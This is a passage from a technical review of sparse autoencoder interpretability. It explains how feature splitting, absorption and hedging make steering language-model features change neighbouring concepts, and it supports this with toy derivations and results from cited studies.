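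*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller picture of one concept with many features, some of them shared. It examines how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant character and four roles it can play: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. Amplifying single features brought out narrow parts of the assistant character. One feature made the characters keep asking whether they could help, another made them comfort the user, and a third made them describe themselves as an AI.

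By the study's measure of relative activation, all five characters shared 24 of the 108 features that passed the filters at an early layer, 20 of 225 at a middle layer and 9 of 196 at a later one. The comforting feature fired in at least 99.5% of the samples for every character. Suppressing every feature that makes up the assistant would therefore probably change the other characters too. Danilov and colleagues mostly steered one feature at a time and did not measure this combined effect.

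### Testing whether concepts use separate features

Karvonen and colleagues built two tests for this problem. The tests check for completeness, meaning that a small set of features holds the whole concept, and isolation, meaning that different concepts use different sets. Both tests set between 5 and 500 features to zero, and the main results use 20.

Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that should identify a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender, because the two go together in its training examples. The test zeroes the features most tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. Gender and profession are neighbouring concepts here in the sense that they co-occur. Targeted Probe Perturbation trains a separate probe for each of several classes, zeroes the features for one class, and checks whether only that class's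 probe loses accuracy.

If splitting makes concepts harder to isolate, wider dictionaries should do worse. On the Spurious Correlation Removal test, most SAE designs got worse as the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries keep some broad features, generally improved. The decline remained when Karvonen and colleagues compared interventions of different sizes, which suggests it isn't only because an intervention on 20 features covers a smaller share of a wider dictionary.

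Karvonen and colleagues suggest splitting as the cause, with absorption as another possibility. The results fit this explanation well but do not prove it. Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones also had less data per feature. The Matryoshka design's advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, and they attribute this to how weakly that model represents concepts such as professions.

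### Gathering a concept into one feature

If an unsupervised SAE spreads a concept over many features, a researcher can use labels to concentrate it in one. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEmnesia* for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They started with an ordinary SAE and assigned each of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles to the feature that responded to it most selectively. Further training encouraged each assigned feature to fire whenever its concept was present, and discouraged object features from firing together with style features. To remove an object, they multiplied the activation of its one assigned feature by a negative number wherever that activation was unusually high.

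The comparison was with SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an unsupervised SAE and may need several features per concept.

| Measure | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Target object removed | 87.16% | 94.65% |
| Other objects still correct | 85.57% | 91.39% |
| Styles still correct | 74.14% | 88.48% |
| Average of the three | 82.29% | 91.51% |
| Settings to try per object | 210 | 7 |

The supervised version removed more of the target and did less damage elsewhere. It also needed much weaker suppression, with an average multiplier of −6.6 instead of −21.25. When nine objects were removed one after another, it reached 92.4% removal, compared with 64% for the other version, but its accuracy on everything else was only 60.9%, compared with 48.4%. On single objects, SalUn, a method that changes the image model's own weights, averaged 94.28%, higher than either version.

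These averages are weak evidence about the closest neighbours. In 10 of the 50 steps that form an image, the most active feature was one shared by cats and dogs, both in SAeUron and in the main version of SAEmnesia. This is not very surprising, since the training separated objects from styles but not one object from another, and Cassano and colleagues report that similar concepts still interfere. A version they trained from scratch reduced the overlap to 3 steps and scored 90.85% on average, so some of the overlap may be avoidable with little loss in score.

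### Splitting as useful detail

Chanin and colleagues do not think splitting is necessarily a problem. The two "L" features are easy to recognise, and whether one feature or two is better depends on the task. The split helps someone who wants to change only how a model handles capital letters, because changing a single "L" feature would also affect how it handles lowercase words. Similarly, a feature for dog breeds is a better target than a general "dog" feature for removing knowledge of breeds without removing dogs from stories.

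This argument works best if the fragments do different things inside the model. Shi and colleagues looked at a reported case of splitting in GPT-2 small and found no study showing that its fragments had separate causal roles. A researcher could check for separate roles by removing each fragment on the same inputs, or adding equal amounts of each, and comparing the effects on the output. If the effects are the same, the fragments are interchangeable pieces of one concept, and choosing a narrower one does not make the intervention more precise.

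## Feature absorption: a specific feature that carries a general concept

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature remains in the dictionary and appears to work. It fires on most of the right inputs but not on some, where a more specific feature represents the general concept as well as its own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature.

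### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose a model represents "animal" by the unit vector $a$, and whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals by the unit vector $g$, which is at right angles to $a$. The activation on a dog sentence is $a + g$. On sentences about other animals it is $a$, if we ignore what distinguishes those animals. The ideal dictionary has an "animal" feature with direction $a$ and a "dog" feature with direction $g$, and a dog sentence activates both at strength 1.

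An SAE can manage with fewer active features. In the absorbed dictionary, the "animal" feature still has direction $a$ but fires only on other animals. The "dog" feature has direction $(a+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ on dog sentences, which rebuilds the input exactly:

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{a+g}{\sqrt{2}} = a + g$$

As with the combined letter-and-case feature, one active feature replaces two, and the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. This works because every dog is an animal, so the SAE never has to reconstruct "dog" without "animal".

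The encoder also has to keep the "animal" feature inactive on dogs. An encoder row of $a - g$ does this, because its inner product with a dog sentence is $1 - 1 = 0$, while its inner product with any other animal sentence is 1. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty rewards every step towards this solution. They describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with an encoder row of $a - \delta g$ for "animal" and a decoder direction of $g + \delta a$ for "dog". The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the average penalty is

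$$p_{\text{dog}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_{\text{dog}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of inputs about dogs and about other animals. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In this proof the "dog" direction gets longer as $\delta$ grows, which most SAEs do not allow. If its length stays at 1, the penalty on a dog sentence is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.

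The proof covers only dictionaries of this form, but training produces the same solution. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four concepts whose directions were at right angles. The SAE learned one clean feature for each concept when the concepts occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only with a second, more general one, it absorbed the general concept into the specific feature.

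Less tidy data led to partial absorption. When the strength of the general concept varied a little, its feature still fired alongside the specific one, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67. Absorption therefore does not require a strict hierarchy. It also appeared in a variant of the TopK SAE, which does not penalize the size of activations, because using one fewer active feature leaves room for another that improves the reconstruction.

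### What each intervention does to an absorbed pair

The table shows how far each intervention on the absorbed dictionary moves the model along $a$ ("animal") and $g$ ("dog"). The cat sentence represents sentences about any animal other than a dog.

| Intervention | Dog sentence | Cat sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Set "dog" to zero | animal −1, dog −1 | no change |
| Set "animal" to zero | no change | animal −1 |
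| Add 4 times "dog" | animal +2.83, dog +2.83 | animal +2.83, dog +2.83 |
| Add 4 times "animal" | animal +4 | animal +4 |
| Clamp "dog" to −3 only when active | animal −3.12, dog −3.12 | no change |
| Clamp "animal" to −3 only when active | no change | animal −4 |

Setting the "dog" feature to zero in the ideal dictionary would turn a sentence about a dog into one about an unspecified animal. In the absorbed dictionary, the same change also removes "animal", which is a side effect because something can be an animal without being a dog.

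Setting "animal" to zero fails in a different way. The edit should remove dogs along with all other animals, but the model processes the dog sentence exactly as it did before. A researcher who tested the edit only on cats and horses would conclude that it worked.

Amplification is less of a problem. Adding "dog" also adds "animal", but every dog is an animal. The ideal "dog" feature would add $g$ alone, which represents "dog" without "animal", a combination that never occurs in this model. Absorption does weaken the amplification, so a push of 4 adds only 2.83 units of "dog".

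Changing the specific feature therefore also changes the general concept, but suppressing the general feature does not affect the specific cases that other features have absorbed.

Absorption can also make sibling features overlap. If a "cat" feature has also absorbed "animal", with direction $(a+c)/\sqrt{2}$, its cosine with "dog" is 0.5, even if $g$ and $c$ are at right angles. Adding 4 times "dog" then raises a reading along the "cat" direction by 2. With the ideal dictionary, adding "dog" would not change the "cat" reading.

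### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption with the same first-letter task they used to detect splits. They compared the SAE features for each letter with a probe trained directly on Gemma-2-2B's activations. No SAE feature identified first letters as well as the probe. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter features made few false detections but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed few words but made many false detections.

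The word "short" is one of the missed words that shows absorption. An SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59 had a "starts with S" feature with an F1 of 0.81. This feature did not fire on "short", although the probe could detect the letter from the model's activation. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the cosine for the "starts with S" feature. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

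Chanin and colleagues then set each feature to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" feature lowered the score by more than 6, while no other feature lowered it by even 0.5. When they repeated the test after removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" direction, the large effect disappeared, so the absorbed letter, rather than anything else about the word, caused the effect.

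To measure how common this is, they defined an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main features, including any fragments that k-sparse probing detects.
2. Collect the words on which none of these features fires, although the probe identifies the letter correctly.
3. Estimate the effect of zeroing each active feature on those words. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction and leads the next feature by at least 1.
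4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe identifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets they trained for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and those with lower L0, the same conditions that favour splitting.

The rate probably underestimates absorption. It leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly, and words for which several features share the absorbed letter. It also stops working after layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. Zeroing a feature on the original word after that layer has little effect, even if the feature has absorbed the letter.

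### Measuring absorption without zeroing features

Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure for SAEBench after inspecting cases that the original had missed. Their version covers every layer, partial absorption, and absorption by several features together. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, explain, it replaces zeroing with a direct measure of how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction. If $p$ is that direction, the share that feature $i$ supplies is

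$$\frac{f_i(x)\,\langle d_i, p \rangle}{\langle x, p \rangle}$$

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of nested spelling concepts was discussed earlier, used a simple form of this measure with SAEBench's thresholds. They counted a word as absorbed if none of the main features fired and another feature supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. This is much faster than zeroing features one by one. However, a probe can find information that the model contains but doesn't use, so the revised measure no longer shows that the absorbing feature affects the answer.

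Among 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the widest TopK SAEs (about 65,000 features) had absorption rates of 22% to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. No TopK SAE with an L0 of at least 160 exceeded 2.4%. ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but some of these low rates are misleading, because an SAE can have a low absorption rate if it lacks a proper general feature. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main features fired on only 9% to 70% of the words with their letter, and no other feature took over the rest.

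Raising L0 reduces absorption, but eventually makes the general feature too broad. For the TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, Zhang and colleagues report these averages over the 26 letters, where a "narrow feature" is one that fires mostly on words with the letter:

| L0 | Words on which only a narrow feature fires | Chance that the general feature fires when a narrow one does | Letters for which the general feature fires on at least half the words |
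|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 4% | 91% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 99% | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 640, absorption has disappeared, but a typical "starts with S" feature would also cover about eight other letters, so amplifying or suppressing it would affect all of them.

### Absorbing features are often not children

Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 of the SAEs, and none of them lay below its parent, the main feature for the letter. They counted one feature as below another if most of the tokens that activate the first also activate the second. The result goes against the example of dogs and animals, which suggests that a concept is absorbed by its own children.

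This count is weaker evidence against the parent-and-child picture than it seems. In the absorbed dictionary above, "dog" does not lie below "animal" either, because the two features never fire together. By definition, absorption means that the parent does not fire when the absorbing feature does, so a test based on firing will rarely place the absorbing feature below its parent.

The stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing features did not start with the letter. In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 features, the main feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with "s". Other features absorbed 486 of these, and a single feature for the letter sequence "st" accounted for 306. But only 56% of the tokens that activated the "st" feature started with "s". It also fired on tokens such as "isStatic" and "RestController", so "contains st" overlaps with "starts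 with s", but neither is a kind of the other.

Many other absorbing features stood for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", which do not all start with the same letter. The meaning of these features is unrelated to first letters. They absorb a letter only because some of the words they fire on start with it.

Intervening on an absorbing feature can therefore affect concepts that merely occur with the feature's own concept. If a "leash" feature has absorbed part of "dog", suppressing it would also weaken "dog" in sentences about leashes, although a leash is not a kind of dog. A researcher who tested only the broader categories that include leashes would miss this effect.

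Absorption can also involve many features. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing features on average, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. To remove a letter completely by zeroing features, a researcher would have to zero dozens of word features too, which would damage those words. Removing only the letter's component from each direction, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", would do less damage.

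Only 19% of the tokens that the letter features missed met the criterion for absorption. Many of the others were foreign words whose first letter the model represents weakly. For example, the main feature for "b" missed 84 Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-" that the probe got right, and other features had absorbed only one of them.

The mechanism is also less clear-cut than in the derivation, where the encoder row for "animal" contains $-g$ to stop that feature from firing on dogs. In the trained SAEs, the encoder rows of general and narrow features were nearly orthogonal. In TopK SAEs with an L0 of 20, the general feature's encoder output was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a narrow feature fired, but other features had higher outputs, so TopK kept those instead.

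These results come from spelling tests on isolated tokens, so they do not show how often absorbing features are true children of the general feature when the concepts are animals or professions. Spelling may exaggerate the mismatch, because a word's first letter usually has little to do with its meaning.

### Evidence for the asymmetry

No study appears to have directly measured the predicted steering asymmetry. The "short" experiment comes close for suppression. Zeroing the specific feature removed the general concept, and zeroing the "starts with S" feature could not have changed anything because it was already at zero. But the experiment covered only one word, and it measured only the effect on the letter, not on the word's meaning.

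Chanin and colleagues also tried to change which letter the model named. They set the feature for the true letter to zero and raised the feature for another letter to its usual value. With the best SAEs, the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain the failures, because zeroing the main feature has no effect when another feature carries the word's letter. They did not check whether the words on which the edit failed were the absorbed ones.

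In *HiPACE*, a different group (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added directions for general and specific concepts to the activations of Pythia-160M. Adding a general direction raised the model's score for the general category, and reversing the direction lowered it. Adding a specific direction raised the general category's score by the same median amount. This fits the prediction that amplifying "dog" also amplifies "animal", but it does not test the asymmetry. Amplifying "dog" should raise the score for "animal" with any dictionary, and the reported results do not show whether a general direction also raised the specific concepts.

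The study also uses "absorption" for something different, the collapse of several specific concepts into one general feature. Suppose $k$ members of a family are present at once, the part that distinguishes each has length $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. Using only the general feature is then cheaper than using one feature per member when

$$\lambda \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

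The collapse can never happen when only one member is present, because a single combined feature such as $a + g$ incurs the same sparsity penalty and leaves no error. It is therefore a risk when a text mentions dogs, cats and horses together, whereas "dog" can absorb "animal" when the text mentions only dogs.

A direct test would start with pairs of general and specific features in which absorption is known to occur. A researcher would zero each feature separately and measure the effect on both concepts, using inputs about the specific concept and inputs about the general one. Comparing these results with those from pairs without absorption would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the dictionary rather than from the concepts.

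### Training SAEs that absorb less

The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues makes absorption more expensive, because each nested dictionary has to rebuild the activation on its own. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Suppose the inner dictionary contains only "animal" and the outer one adds "dog". If "animal" fires on a dog sentence, the inner reconstruction is $a$, with an error of 1. If "animal" does not fire because "dog" has absorbed it, the inner reconstruction is zero, with an error of 2. The outer reconstruction is exact in both cases, so a standard SAE would have the same reconstruction error, but the Matryoshka loss doubles from 1 to 2.

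In an artificial test with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the general features, while a standard SAE with the same number of features absorbed them. On Gemma-2-2B, it had much lower absorption than standard designs at an L0 of 40, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that it had the best absorption scores of the seven designs in SAEBench but did worse on reconstruction.

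*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that separate training runs will learn the same useful features. The small inner dictionaries also encourage feature hedging, in which a feature takes in part of a correlated concept.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Training assigns features to parents, and a child can fire only when its parent does:

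$$f^*_{\text{child}}(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}}(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "dog" is a child of "animal", it can no longer replace "animal", because the rule silences a child whenever its parent is silent. The two features have to rebuild the dog sentence together. Suppressing "animal" should also suppress "dog", and a researcher could do this by setting "animal" to zero and then applying the rule again.

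Two features can fire together without being a real parent and child. In one Tree SAE, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so a test based only on firing would classify the politics feature as a child of the time feature. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both features' decoder directions to align with the child's concept, and they design the training loss to encourage this. Some of the learned pairs still fail this requirement.

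On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features and an L0 of 32 to 80, Tree SAEs absorbed about as little as Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed more accurately than either. Their main drawback was a large number of features that never fired. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but absorbed more than TopK SAEs, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of low absorption.

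A tree also gives each feature at most one parent, which fits "dog" and "animal" better than it fits many features in trained SAEs. The "st" feature, for example, overlaps with "starts with s" without belonging under it. In their geometric study, Zhang and colleagues argue for SAEs with a more general structure, in which a feature can have several parents. Whichever structure an SAE uses, a low absorption score shows only that general features fire where they should, not that steering with them has fewer side effects.

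## Features that mix correlated concepts

A feature can activate on all the right inputs and still have a direction that includes part of another concept. One cause is feature hedging, which happens when a dictionary is too narrow to give every concept its own feature. A feature for one concept then includes part of a correlated concept. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes this to the reconstruction error in the training loss, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

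### Why squared error rewards a mixture

Suppose a model represents "dog" by the unit vector $v_1$ and "leash" by the unit vector $v_2$, at right angles to it, and an SAE has room for only one feature. Of the inputs, 30% mention a dog without a leash, 10% mention both, and the rest mention neither. If the feature reads and writes along a direction proportional to $v_1 + t\,v_2$, the average squared error is

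$$\frac{0.3\,t^2 + 0.1\,(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}$$

A pure "dog" feature ($t = 0$) has an error of 0.10, and an even mixture ($t = 1$) has an error of 0.15. The minimum is about 0.07, at $t \approx 0.3$. This slight mixture has a lower error than the pure feature because squaring gives small errors little weight. Moving from $t = 0$ to $t = 0.3$ raises the error on a dog without a leash from 0 to 0.08, but lowers the error on a dog with a leash from 1 to 0.45. Dogs without leashes are three times as common, but the decrease is more than six times as large as the increase.

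Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these probabilities and found the minimum between the two concepts. The minimum was still between them when they swapped the probabilities, so that the two concepts appeared together three times as often as the first appeared alone. The formula then gives a minimum at $t \approx 0.85$, close to an even mixture. A sparsity penalty made no visible difference in either case. Leashes appear only with dogs here, so including some "leash" doesn't make the feature fire on any more inputs.

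### How correlation sets the sign

They also trained SAEs with a single feature on artificial data containing two concepts, and varied how often the second concept appeared with and without the first.

| Relation | Second concept when the first is present | Second concept when the first is absent | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first concept only |
| Second occurs only with first | 20% | 0% | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
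| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

The negative case is less strange than it looks. Besides its features, the decoder adds a constant vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$, to every reconstruction. Under squared error, the best guess for an unknown quantity is its average. If the feature fires exactly when the first concept is present, $b_{\text{dec}}$ should therefore supply the second concept's average level on all other inputs, $q_0$. The feature then has to correct this to the average level when the first concept is present, $q_1$:

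$$d \;\propto\; v_1 + (q_1 - q_0)\,v_2$$

When the concepts are negatively correlated, $q_1 - q_0 = -0.1$, so the feature subtracts part of what $b_{\text{dec}}$ adds. When they are independent, the difference is zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ should contain the second concept at strength 0.2, as it does in the trained SAE. When the second concept occurs only with the first, the formula gives 0.2, slightly less than the observed quarter. The encoder also mixes the concepts, so the feature fires more strongly when both are present.

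A high sparsity penalty can prevent positive mixing, because a "dog" feature that contains some "leash" also fires on leashes without dogs, which the penalty discourages. It can't prevent negative mixing, because that never makes the feature fire more. Adding a second feature, so that the SAE had as many features as concepts, prevented both kinds of mixing even though the concepts were still correlated.

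### Hedging in language models

In real language models, Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new features, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new features. If the old features had contained pieces of concepts that now have their own features, they should lose those pieces. The measure, called hedging degree, is

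$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of old features and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the decoder directions of old feature $i$ in the two runs. $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps the part of that difference that lies along the new features' directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. Absorption would alter an old feature's encoder but not its decoder direction, so a positive score points to hedging.

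In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was far worse at 4,096 features or fewer, but it never reached zero. In one case, the new feature fired on web style sheets. The old feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Before the new feature was added, amplifying "rel" would also have pushed the model towards style sheets.

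The score rises with the number of features added, up to about 250, so it is better for comparing SAEs than for judging how much damage hedging does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give a better idea of how much hedging matters. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts and trained SAEs with only 4,096 features. Stronger random correlations generally improved reconstruction and slightly reduced how accurately features detected their concepts. The effect was modest compared with superposition's. But the data also contained a hierarchy, an extreme form of correlation, so the test probably understates how much correlation matters overall.

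### When L0 is too low

A dictionary with enough features can still mix concepts if too few features may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five concepts at right angles to one another. Each concept was present in 40% of inputs, so the average number per input, the "true L0", was 2. The first concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another.

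An SAE with five features and an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts perfectly. A second SAE started from the correct solution and was trained at an L0 of 1.8. Its features for the last four concepts each included some of the first concept but none of the other three, so the mixing followed the correlation matrix. With a correlation of −0.4, these features included a negative amount of the first concept. With no correlation, the features did not mix concepts. Below an L0 of 1.7, the features barely resembled the concepts.

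A short proof shows why training moves away from the correct solution. Suppose an input contains two concepts at strength 1, but only the first concept's feature is allowed to fire, which leaves a squared error of 1. Tilting that feature's direction by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards the omitted concept reduces the error by about $2\varepsilon$. On other inputs the tilt adds an error of order $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always reduces the overall error.

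The proof assumes an SAE without $b_{\text{dec}}$ and predicts positive mixing for any two concepts that sometimes compete for a place, so it doesn't explain why uncorrelated concepts stayed separate or why negative correlation gave negative mixing. The averaging argument above explains both, since the trained SAEs did have a $b_{\text{dec}}$.

In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 11 again learned every concept. At an L0 of 18 many features were still correct, but at 5 every feature was mixed. Yet the dictionary trained at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to choose the wrong dictionary.

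### What a mixed direction does to an intervention

Suppose the "dog" feature's direction is proportional to $v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$, as in the first example. Decoder directions have length 1, so a push of 5 moves the activation by

$$5 \cdot \frac{v_1 + 0.3\,v_2}{\sqrt{1.09}} \;\approx\; 4.79\,v_1 + 1.44\,v_2$$

If the second concept is negatively correlated with dogs, the same push moves it down by 1.44.

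| Push | Mixed-in part | "Dog" | Second concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | Positive | +4.79 | +1.44 |
| +5 | Negative | +4.79 | −1.44 |
| −5 | Positive | −4.79 | −1.44 |
| −5 | Negative | −4.79 | +1.44 |

Suppressing a feature can therefore amplify another concept. When the second concept is "leash", the 1.44 adds to the associated rise that even a perfect "dog" feature would cause.

Setting the feature to zero is milder, but it still changes "leash". If the encoder reads along the same mixed direction, zeroing the feature on a sentence about a dog without a leash leaves "leash" at −0.28. On a sentence with both, it removes 0.36 of "leash", although the researcher wanted to remove only "dog".

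The damage grows when a feature mixes in many concepts. If the "dog" feature also contained 0.3 of each of ten other concepts, a push of 5 would move "dog" by only 3.63 and each of the others by 1.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that such a push can produce combinations that never occur in training, such as one token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. A negative amount of a concept may also have no meaning in the model. They suspect that this helps explain disappointing results from steering with SAEs, but did not test it.

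These side effects depend on which concepts are correlated in the SAE's training text, and those concepts are not necessarily similar in meaning. One example is a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together. A researcher who chose test concepts by similarity of meaning would miss this. How often concepts appear together is a better guide to which ones are at risk, including pairs that appear together unusually rarely.

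Steering experiments give less clear evidence about low L0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled texts to choose features in Gemma-2-9B and found signs that SAEs with either low or high L0 could steer the model successfully. Jørgensen and Hansen scored whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction and included the target concept, so a mixed feature could score well even if it also affected correlated concepts.

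*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) measured drift towards classes other than the target. It compared an SAE with an otherwise identical autoencoder whose penalty does not favour sparsity. Steering with the SAE caused less drift in all three models tested. Some sparsity therefore seems to help, though too much could still cause harm.

### Choosing L0

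In a language model the true L0 is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from the average overlap between decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\langle d_i, d_j \rangle|$$

where $m$ is the number of features. If "dog" and "cat" are at right angles in the model but each feature also contains 0.3 of "pet food", their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.08. Mixing should therefore raise $c_{\text{dec}}$, and in the 50-concept test it was lowest at the true L0.

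Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with about 33,000 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. As they lowered L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise sharply at an L0 of around 200. Across more than 100 tasks, small groups of features also identified labelled concepts best near that value. This agreement is the main evidence from real models that a low L0 mixes concepts, although it doesn't show which concepts are mixed. Most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

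Newer SAEs do not have higher L0s. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with target L0s of 10, 50, 100 or 150. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people who want to steer. The best L0 may be different for Gemma 3, but researchers using these SAEs have good reason to test correlated concepts.

The method has several limits:

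- In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0. It is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one.
- Computing the curve requires training many SAEs. An automatic search during training worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.
- The best L0 depends on width. For an SAE with 25 features trained on the 50 concepts, it was about 7.6 instead of 11, and some hedging remained even there.
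- One L0 may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, some features in Gemma-2-2B seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

Starting training with too low an L0 is also hard to undo. Many features stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, whereas the SAE learned the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to 11.

### The trade-off between hedging and absorption

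| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Typical relation between the concepts | One nearly always implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Higher L0 | Better | Better, until L0 is too high |
| Effect on the general feature's encoder | Subtracts the specific concept | Adds the specific concept |

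Raising L0 from a very low value reduces both hedging and absorption, so the trade-off between them depends mainly on width. Narrow SAEs hedge because many concepts have no feature of their own, and widening the SAE adds specific features that can absorb general concepts.

Matryoshka SAEs absorb less, but their small inner dictionaries hedge like any narrow SAE. Since the two errors change the general feature's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving each nested dictionary's loss a weight, $\beta_m$:

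$$\sum_m \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

The test used a general concept and three specific ones, each present in 15% of the inputs that contained the general concept. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary, the SAE learned all four almost perfectly. But when the specific concepts had frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight worked for all three. At the best weight, 0.17, the general feature still hedged slightly towards the most common specific concept, and the feature for the rarest absorbed a little of the general concept.

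In a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each inner dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This SAE did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on Targeted Probe Perturbation, one of SAEBench's two isolation tests. The other test, Spurious Correlation Removal, should measure much the same thing, but its scores improved when the inner dictionaries had higher weights. They could not fully explain why the results differed.

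## Why separate features can still have overlapping effects

Splitting, absorption and mixing are all faults in the dictionary. A researcher might hope that an SAE without these faults would make it possible to change one concept at a time. That hope rests on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each feature fires on one concept only.
2. The features have separate directions in the model's activation space.
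3. Therefore, steering one feature changes one concept.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the premises describe the layer where the SAE is applied and the conclusion is about how later layers respond to the push. In the first-order estimate given earlier, the side effect on concept $j$ depends on $\langle \nabla R_j, d_i \rangle$, which can be large even when $\langle d_i, d_j \rangle$ is small. The argument also needs the premise that the later layers compute each concept without using the directions of the others.

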